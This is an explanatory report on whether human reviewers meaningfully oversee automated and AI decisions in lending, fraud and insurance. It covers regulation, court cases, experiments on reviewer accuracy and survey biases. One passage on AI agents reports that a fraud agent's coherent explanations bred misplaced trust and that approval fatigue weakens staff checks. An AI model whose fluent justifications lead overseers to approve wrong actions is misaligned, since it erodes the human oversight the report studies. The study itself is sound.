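The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks do not meet the test, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The firm should also record how the reviewer took part. The ICO adds that heavy use of profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, can make it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge a result.

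By this standard, most of the six positions where a firm can place a person don't count. A committee that approves a credit model acts too early, while an auditor who samples old cases and an employee who hears appeals act too late. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets customers' credit limits in real time and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The bank has human oversight in the broad sense, but its decisions lack meaningful human involvement.

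The timing rule also affects fraud work. The ICO says that freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision. If software imposes the freeze and an adviser lifts it an hour later, the adviser acted too late for this to count as human involvement in the decision.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), the final version was due in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous version remains available until the final version is published. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that a statutory code of practice will follow.

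Even the regulator has had trouble matching the legal test to survey answers. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, defines automated decision-making as having no meaningful human involvement, then says that 55% of financial firms' AI applications used it in 2024. That figure comes from the Bank of England's survey and includes semi-autonomous systems that refer some cases to people. The survey did not ask whether human involvement was meaningful in the legal sense, so it cannot show how many systems would pass the legal test.

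The same assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making, and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. That inference depends on the labels being accurate. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO looked at about 30 employers' use of recruitment software and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions.

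The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on software even if a person could have made the decision instead, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected negotiations to take at least two to three years (*DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025).

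### What the EU AI Act adds for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk. Calling such a system "decision support" does not change that, because the act exempts some systems that only assist people, but never those that profile individuals.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is unusual in a law because it addresses the risk that a person with full authority may still defer to the machine.

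Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. A bank could not satisfy this by naming an untrained junior employee whose manager forbids overrides.

Neither article requires a person to examine each loan application. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit. A lender might therefore comply with Article 14 by having a trained supervisor monitor the model and intervene when needed, even though its individual refusals would still count as solely automated under Article 22.

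The act excludes AI for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk credit category. A bank can therefore let a card-fraud model block payments without meeting these oversight duties, although Article 22 may still apply if the consequences for the customer are serious enough.

The duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That amendment is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22. When European banks say today that their credit models have human oversight, they are not yet reporting compliance with Articles 14 and 26.

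### America requires reasons, not a reviewer

Federal credit law allows an American lender to refuse a loan by software alone, provided it follows the same rules on discrimination and notice as any other lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, generally require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses the loan, it must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as a specific reason.

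If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell the applicant which bureau supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. Neither act entitles her to have a person at the lender reconsider the application.

The American approach may be more useful than a hurried review for the woman whose file contains another person's debts. She has paid her bills on time, so a notice citing "delinquent obligations" would tell her that something is wrong, and she would know which bureau to contact. An underwriter who sees only the muddled file would probably agree with the refusal. But the American approach puts the work on the applicant, who has to read the notice, order the report and pursue the bureau. The loan may no longer be available when she finishes.

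California has added a test closer to the European one. From 1 January 2027, Rijo reports, its rules on automated decision-making will apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, including lending decisions. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Some bank lending will fall outside the rules, because California's privacy act exempts personal data that federal financial-privacy law already governs.

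The proposed federal SECURE Data Act would require disclosure of profiling that drives decisions on healthcare, housing or employment, and a way to opt out of it, according to PPC Land. Its account does not include credit among the areas covered.

### Cases in which someone checked

The clearest test of a claimed human review comes from outside finance. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings on automated decisions, which the legal scholar Biber cites. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team of employees had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

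The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers personally before deactivating them. Uber's failure to substantiate its claim of real human involvement was enough, without proof that the reviewers had done nothing.

A lender could easily fail in the same way. It might tell a court that two underwriters approved every refusal, but be unable to say who they were, what they looked at, or whether either could have contacted the applicant.

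In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for similar conduct between 2018 and 2022, when the company automatically deactivated drivers and failed to inform them properly. It found that software had suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed others because of low customer ratings. The CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

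Uber disputes part of this and is appealing. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The dispute over permanent deactivations is about whether any person was involved, while the 2023 ruling was about whether the people involved did enough.

In September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted a claim of human involvement and found no breach of Article 22. The case concerned software that the public employment service had developed to estimate job seekers' prospects. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the advisers' full authority over decisions was central to the ruling, and that they could override the software's assessment. The Supreme Administrative Court had overturned an earlier judgment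 in December 2023 and asked for a fresh review. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) analyse that decision together with SCHUFA.

This is a more generous test than Uber faced in Amsterdam, partly because the court had less evidence of actual practice to examine. A regulator's ban in 2020 had effectively shut the system down, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. The court could establish what powers the advisers had, but it had no recent decisions showing how often they used them. Advisers in Poland's similar scheme formally had the same power but little freedom to use it.

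Credit cases have so far involved little dispute over what human reviewers did. In one, an Austrian energy supplier refused a customer because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The bureau maintained that its scores did not significantly influence its clients' decisions, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. But datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the refusal took about a minute and that the data-protection authority found no human involvement when it reconstructed the decision. In September 2025 the authority declared the scoring unlawful and barred KSV1870 from repeating such checks on the customer without his consent, according to noyb (2025), the campaign group that brought his complaint. The score had also been wrong, and the bureau later raised it.

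The timing decided that case because it left no room for a review. In Hamburg, nobody claimed that a review had taken place. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had rejected several credit-card applicants despite their good credit. When the applicants asked why, the company did not explain the decisions adequately. It accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced substantially because the company cooperated and improved its process.

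Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. Neither German lender was fined for lacking an underwriter. Both could have kept their refusals automated and avoided the fines by explaining the refusals properly, as long as these fell within one of Article 22's exceptions.

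### Applying the tests to thousands of decisions

Lawyers and regulators can quickly tell whether most decisions are solely automated, even at a large lender. The hypothetical lender with 10,000 applications a month refers 1,000 to underwriters and refuses 3,500 automatically. Those refusals are solely automated, regardless of the lender's committees or appeals process. If an underwriter reviewed one in ten of them before the letters went out, 350 might gain meaningful human involvement, but the other 3,150 would still be solely automated.

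The lender can comply without having a person review every refusal. At half an hour per file, reviewing all 3,500 would take 1,750 hours a month, or about 14 underwriters. If the lender openly treats the refusals as automated and 2% of the refused applicants ask for human review, it needs 35 hours a month. It would also have to give clear explanations and, in the EU, satisfy one of the exceptions. On this view, the tests are workable at high volume because they allow a firm either to review decisions properly or to automate them openly, and prohibit only presenting automated decisions as if a person had really reviewed them.

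The objection is that the 1,000 referrals are the difficult cases. Nobody outside the lender can tell from a completed workflow whether an underwriter weighed the relevant factors or merely clicked. *When is a decision automated?*, an article on classifying such decisions, argues that the legal categories do not fit the many systems that assist people instead of replacing them. In a single application, a person may examine the affordability figures closely, accept the fraud check on trust and follow the credit score out of habit. Under the law, the whole decision must still count as either automated or human.

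Courts can determine whether human involvement was real for a few drivers by questioning the company about each one. A regulator cannot do that for every loan, so it needs a way to judge reviewers in bulk. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO suggested during earlier work on AI audits that firms' monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its output. Their decisions might then count as solely automated. A careful underwriter who agrees because the model is usually right would not be flagged if they could show that assessment.

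The tests can therefore be used at scale if the firm has to prove that its reviews are real, but they are weak if a regulator has to prove that the reviews are not. Even strict proof would leave a gap, because none of the tests requires a reviewer to catch a minimum share of the system's errors. An underwriter who studied the muddled credit file carefully and still refused the woman would legally count as meaningfully involved.

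## How often do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

No reliable general figure exists for the share of an AI system's mistakes that reviewers in banks catch. The invented bank's underwriters were simply assumed to spot 60% of the mistakes in the files they read. Experiments in finance usually measure whether profits, defaults or fairness improve when a person can overrule the system. They suggest that people improve decisions a little when they have information the model lacks, and can make decisions worse when they are tired, under pressure or too sure of their own judgement.

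Such results are a poor guide to the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 80 are wrong. One underwriter overrides 60, correcting 36 mistakes and introducing 24 new ones. Another overrides 20, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing four. Both end up with 12 fewer wrong decisions than the model alone, so they would score the same in an experiment that measured only accuracy, even though the first caught 45% of the model's mistakes and the second caught 20%.

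### Can overseers correct a discriminatory system?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Their study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who completed two tasks in February 2023. They added up numbers against the clock as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a small loan, which tripled, and chose how much to send back, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

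Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, a fair model or neither. The researchers warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help much. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair models removed that preference, while the generic models turned it into a bias against women. Nationality bias persisted even with the fair models.

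The professionals often went against the models' advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a model even when it performs well. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Although they gave the advice little weight, it still changed whom they favoured.

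The experiment does not give a detection rate, because discrimination shows up in a pattern of choices rather than in any single choice. A banker who picks a man over a woman may have done so because of his income. Correcting the bias could also have cost the bankers money, since their pay depended on repayments and the generic lending model was more accurate than the fair one (92% against 85%, though the researchers did not check either figure on a separate group of applicants). In later interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

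*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to both sexes than either the AI or recruiters working alone. The recruiters decided when to look at the suggestions, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. The agency also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from the recruiters, while the professionals in the European experiment could see each applicant's gender and nationality.

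### Does human judgement improve lending?

Two earlier randomised experiments had different results. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All used a platform that calculated a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit based on their own knowledge.

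The suppliers with the slider ended up with less risky customers. But the whole reduction in risk came from very opaque private firms, which had no public financial statements or social media accounts. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to risk, except where suppliers were competing for the same customer. In those cases, suppliers with the slider took on more risk and won more sales. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

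Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared automated and human underwriting of car loans. The automated process earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. People and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, which are the loans lenders tend to refer to an underwriter.

The two findings are compatible if "opaque" and "complex" describe different problems. A model has little data on an opaque borrower, so a supplier who has visited the warehouse can add information. A complex application may contain plenty of data that a person finds hard to combine, which gives the model the advantage. The lender cannot tell from a high-risk score whether a case is opaque or complex.

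Later evidence from China fits this distinction. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined a small-business lender whose AI recommends whether to lend, how much and at what price. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For 18,490 loans approved in 2024, the researchers estimated what the lender would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 on the AI's terms, and exceeded the AI's estimated profit in 57% of cases.

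The officers added more value when their notes mentioned information such as a relative's willingness to help repay the loan. They added less when the borrower already had loans from other institutions, and the AI therefore had more hard data to analyse. The estimates assume that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms. They also leave out applicants the officers refused, so they don't measure how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

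Staff may improve on a model's predictions even when they see the same data. LendingClub, an American lending platform, selected some borrowers at random for verification by staff. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared them with unverified borrowers who had identical credit profiles. Staff raised the interest rate on average, and their adjustments helped to predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction. Woo and colleagues conclude that staff interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But if verification included asking for proof of income, staff may have had information the algorithm lacked. They may also have raised some rates out of caution about being wrong, which makes creditworthy borrowers pay more.

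*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications in which people and an algorithm working together outperformed either alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The successful approach was closer to that of the second invented underwriter, who overrides rarely and is usually right.

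Giving a person the final decision can also leave quality unchanged. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and let human bankers make the final decision on AI-generated investment advice. They report that this did not reduce the quality of the advice, and that customers were more likely to follow it than advice from AI alone. Customers benefited from this extra trust because the advice was good. If a banker had missed a serious mistake, her involvement would presumably have made customers more likely to act on it.

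### Fraud alerts, case files and AI agents

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer, sometimes with an explanation of the fraud model's score. The explanations seemed to make the analysts more accurate, but the researchers had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The share of fraudulent payments was 15%, the actual rate. Analysts could accept a payment, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers also weighted errors by the money at stake:

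*percent dollar regret = 1 − realised revenue ÷ possible revenue*

Possible revenue is what the retailer would earn if analysts classified every payment correctly, so a mistake about a $2,000 order counts far more than one about a $20 order. The analysts reviewed 500 payments in each of seven set-ups, two of which showed them random or irrelevant explanations for comparison. This time Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that the real explanations helped. Three analysts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the earlier, more favourable result came from the same three people.

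Such an experiment would be harder to run on money-laundering analysts, because banks rarely learn which closed alerts were wrong. A closer comparison may be court staff who check documents. In Los Angeles, they review up to 30,000 requests a year for judgments against debtors, most of whom never respond to the claim. They have about four minutes per case to check a list of more than a dozen requirements.

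*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a debt collector's request for a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment; in 10%, the debtor should have owed less; and in 32%, the debt collector should have had to correct errors before the court granted the request. The audit shows that hurried human reviewers can miss many errors, but it doesn't measure what share they catch, and the errors came from debt collectors rather than AI.

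The researchers then had 66 law students review cases, either unaided or with an AI assistant that cited the passage behind each recommendation. The students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the benefit in a four-minute review could be quite different.

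AI agents give reviewers more to read and approve. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an agent that could depart from a fraud model's verdict and explain why. The agent's coherent explanations were "a source of misplaced confidence" and not evidence of better judgement. An analyst who reads a fluent case for releasing a payment could easily trust it too much.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive repeated requests from an agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes automated tests. These observations come mostly from software development, and they do not include a rate at which people catch an agent's harmful actions. A bank that requires staff to approve each of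 an agent's 300 daily refunds therefore has little evidence for estimating how many wrong refunds they will stop.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as the underwriter does when confirming the refusal of a woman with another person's debts in her file. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when an investigator trusts a summary of the car wash's account that leaves out its largest supplier. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the screen and how accountable the person is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

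Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who tries to think for herself. If she sees a 30% chance of default before she opens the file, she may start from 30% and adjust it instead of forming her own estimate from the evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical pathology, found that AI predictions anchored people's judgments whether or not the system was accurate. People relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Those with more experience relied on it less, which made them less prone to bias but could also lead them to ignore good advice.

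Mistakes are also harder to catch when they are rare. Suppose one in 100 of a model's recommendations is wrong and an underwriter reviews ten a day. She will see a mistake about once every two working weeks. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, she will spend more than 33 hours checking for each mistake she could find, and nearly all of that time will seem wasted. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff growing bored and missing errors when models are usually right. Improving a model can therefore make its remaining mistakes more likely to get through.

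The clearest evidence on workload comes from a large Chinese bank. In *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied about 146,000 retail loan applications, which a central system assigned to loan officers. Compared with the least busy officers, the busiest spent 53% less time on applicants of low socioeconomic status and 38% less on those of high status. Approval rates fell by 45% relative to their average for the low-status group but barely changed for the high-status group. The officers had no AI advice, and Huang and colleagues did not know who later defaulted, so they could not count the mistaken refusals. They did show that busy officers saved time unevenly, relying on labels on the front page of the application. An AI recommendation on that page would be an even simpler shortcut.

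Fear of blame is harder to isolate. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the model has made a visible personal mistake, while one who wrongly agrees with it can blame the model. Woo and colleagues suggest that such concerns may explain some of the staff's caution at LendingClub, but they did not test this separately.

Holding staff accountable for results can reduce one problem and worsen another. In July 2024 the Chinese small-business lender began to judge its loan officers by default rates as well as by the number of loans they approved. Before the change, officers' decisions on borrowers from their home town added about 1.6 percentage points less profit, relative to loan size, than their other decisions. Afterwards the gap was 0.3 points and no longer statistically significant. But working at peak hours, which had made no difference before, now reduced the value they added by 0.6 points.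 Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have unintentionally worsened mental fatigue.

### Do oversight rules legitimise poor systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting and correcting a bad prediction. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm. If something goes wrong, that person tends to get the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

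Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification. Green wrote about governments, but his reasoning also applies to banks. A lender that cannot defend its credit model on accuracy or fairness should not be able to justify using it by adding an underwriter whose detection rate nobody has measured.

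*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, supports the first part of his argument. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Judges are trained professionals with full authority over the decision, but for most of them this was not enough to improve on the algorithm.

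Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad for lending, because reviewers do add value when they have information the model lacks. The suppliers who knew their opaque customers added value, and so did the Chinese loan officers who asked about a borrower's family. But this argument applies only to cases where the reviewer has such information. A bank cannot use the good work of underwriters who telephone applicants to justify refusals that a colleague confirms using only the data the model had.

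The reply also does little to weaken his point about legitimacy. In the European experiment, the professionals overseeing the generic models did not prevent discriminatory results, even though they had received a warning. Removing gender and nationality from the models did more for fairness between men and women than having a person oversee the biased models.

### Which remedies have worked?

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the "cognitive forcing" methods that have reduced over-reliance on AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such methods reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did, but participants disliked the most effective versions. The participants were online volunteers answering questions about nutrition, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to underwriting. A lender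 could apply the idea by hiding the score until the underwriter has recorded a provisional decision. This would take more of her time, and she would still need a good reason to choose one answer over the other when they differed.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This may help to explain why citations worked for the law students. A reader can open a cited page and see whether a date is there, but cannot easily check a statement that income contributed 12 points to a score.

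In lending, explanations have helped reviewers when they exposed something odd. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, evaluators who saw the factors behind the recommendation did not disagree with it much more often, but their overrides were more selective and effective. They were better at noticing when those factors contradicted each other. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a field experiment with an Asian microloan company and found that evaluators did best with both explanations and a large amount of information about the borrower. The combination also reduced gender bias. A reviewer who has little information to compare an explanation with is less likely to find a contradiction.

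Reviewers may also miss mistakes because they avoid information that would reveal them. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or borrowers who were not White. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial. Bank staff could therefore choose not to use an explanation tool even if it works well.

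The evidence for requiring written reasons is indirect. The Chinese lender requires its officers to give written reasons for every decision. Officers who wrote the longest comments added about 0.4 percentage points more profit relative to the size of the loan. They may have written more because they had learned more about the borrower, in which case making other officers write more would achieve nothing. To measure the requirement's effect, a lender would have to impose it only on randomly chosen cases.

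Reviewers may also do better if they stop trying to check everything. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred to focus on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded how participants experienced these approaches but not how many errors they caught. Focusing on borderline cases would miss the AI's confident mistakes.

### From the laboratory to a bank's queue

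The two fraud experiments show how much a seemingly small difference in design, here the share of payments that are fraudulent, can matter. Suppose an analyst catches 80% of fraudulent payments and wrongly rejects 20% of legitimate ones. If half of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, she rejects 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 80% of her rejections are right. If only 15% are fraudulent, she rejects 120 correctly and 170 wrongly, so only 41% are right. In practice, she would probably also catch a smaller share of the fraud in the second case, because people search less carefully for something they seldom find.

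Laboratory tasks also tend to be short. A volunteer who judges 12 pairs of applicants does not have time to become bored, lose her skills or learn that her manager dislikes overrides. But she usually can't call the applicant or ask a senior colleague for help, which are among the most useful things a real underwriter can do. Experiments may therefore overstate how carefully bank staff read routine cases and understate how much they can contribute to unusual ones.

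Some effects seem to run in the same direction in different settings. Time pressure increased reliance on AI in the pathology study, and heavy workloads and peak hours were associated with worse or more hurried decisions at the two Chinese lenders. The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how often the model is wrong, what information the reviewer can get and how her employer pays her. A bank that wants to know its detection rate has to measure it in its own review queue, for example by adding test cases with known errors, and measure it again when it changes the model or the workload.

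## Why might firms' answers overstate real review, or understate it?

Firms' answers probably overstate how often a person reviews an AI system's decisions, chiefly because surveys let firms count almost any human role as oversight. Australia's financial regulator has documented this directly. There are good reasons to suspect other biases, some of which would make firms understate review, but the evidence for most of them is indirect.

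### What Australian firms meant by "human in the loop"

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) examined 624 AI use cases that 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice were using or developing in December 2023. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) reports that most of the firms said most of their models had a human in the loop, but they meant very different arrangements by this. In some, a person used the model's output to make a decision. In others, the model referred exceptions to a person, people helped train the model, or staff tested it periodically.

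When a model refers only exceptions to a person, that person reviews only those cases, and people who train or test a model aren't reviewing its decisions about individual customers.

A hypothetical firm has 100 models. For 20 of them, staff make every decision themselves with the model's help. For another 40, staff receive only the exceptions. Staff helped to train 15 more and periodically test another 15. The remaining ten have no such involvement. If it counts all these kinds of involvement, the firm could say that 90% of its models have a human in the loop, although a person examines every decision for only 20%.

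ASIC does not say how common each arrangement was, so nobody can calculate how far the real firms overstated their review. It relied on the firms' answers and documents and on meetings with 12 of the firms, and did not test the outcomes of individual use cases. Its findings are good evidence that firms use the phrase loosely, but not of how carefully staff read the cases they receive.

Vague definitions can lead firms to understate human review as well as overstate it. ASIC's examples of automated decisions include fraud models that refer a transaction to a person if its score exceeds a threshold. A bank that followed this example would report its fraud system as automated even if its analysts examined hundreds of payments a day.

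### Answering from the policy

The person who completes a survey for a large bank may work in compliance or risk management, away from the staff who review cases. She can look up the policy, which requires an underwriter to assess every referral, but she would have to ask another department for its logs to find out how many files the underwriters opened last month. If she answers from the policy, she reports how the control is designed rather than how it operates, without meaning to mislead.

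Firms could easily overstate real review in the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey, because it defined semi-autonomous systems by the human oversight they were designed to have. Many firms also had trouble judging their own systems. Of those using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding.

A firm's practice can differ greatly from its policy. At one stage, for example, Block's analysts on average started investigations after the deadline for finishing them. An employee who relied on the written procedures to answer a survey would have described a much faster review than customers were getting.

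A lawsuit against Cigna, an American health insurer, alleges a larger gap. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (2025), the patients suing Cigna allege it said that physicians would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. They allege that its physicians instead used an algorithm called PxDx to deny claims in batches, without evaluating each one.

The lawsuit followed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of review in total. Courthouse News adds that a single doctor would deny as many as 60,000 claims a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

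Cigna calls the investigation "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. A judge has allowed class claims to proceed without ruling on whether they are true. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by then (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). If the patients are right, Cigna could have accurately answered "yes" to a survey that asked whether a doctor signs off each denial.

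Firms could find such gaps through internal checks, but these may be weak too. Australia's prudential regulator saw examples of assurance practices that had not kept pace with AI, according to the law firm Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*.

### Relying on the supplier's word

A respondent who does ask colleagues how a system works may get only the supplier's description of it. Most firms in the 2026 British survey relied mainly on what their suppliers told them. Some of the Australian firms could not tell ASIC what type of model they were using, because another company had built it.

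One Australian firm used a model to predict which customers would default on credit. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee said the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the outside platform behind it. The report called the model a black box and said there was no way to explain how its variables affected an applicant's score. The firm kept using the model for several more months before switching to a simpler one.

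The score was only one input into credit decisions, so the firm could have reported in a survey that its AI merely informed those decisions. But an employee who doubted an applicant's score could not have found out what had produced it. The firm's managers learned this from an internal review, and a firm that had not done one might give the same survey answer with more confidence.

### Which firms answer

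The 2026 British survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. A firm that has lost track of its AI systems may give up on a long questionnaire or never start it, so the firms that answer may be better governed than those that don't.

Of the 196 firms that took part, only 105 completed the full survey, and around half of those reported ongoing monitoring. If 60 of the other 91 firms also use AI, but only 30% of those monitor it continuously, the rate for all 165 AI users would be about 43%. Including the firms that didn't respond to the survey would lower the rate further if even fewer of them did so.

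The survey could also understate human review. Firms that use a lot of AI have more reason to answer a survey about it, and they may automate more of their decisions. A sample with too many of these firms could show less human review than is typical, even if their policies were excellent.

Two British surveys show how much the choice of firms can matter. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The figure was 75% in the survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in 2024. The government's figure includes estate agents and other property businesses, and across the economy large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI. The surveys may also have defined AI differently. The 54-point gap is a reason not to apply the regulators' percentages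 to every financial firm in Britain, but given these other possible explanations, it does not measure self-selection.

Chance also matters when only 105 firms answer. If they were a random sample, a reported rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%, and finding two firms with broadly autonomous agents would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.2% to 7%. If the next survey finds four such firms, that will be very weak evidence of a trend, even if the authorities ask the question in exactly the same words.

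### Giving the regulator the approved answer

Firms know that their regulators favour human oversight, and in Britain the authorities that run the survey also supervise the firms that answer it. The Bank of England publishes only anonymised totals, which protects a firm from public embarrassment, but the firm may still worry about what its supervisor will think.

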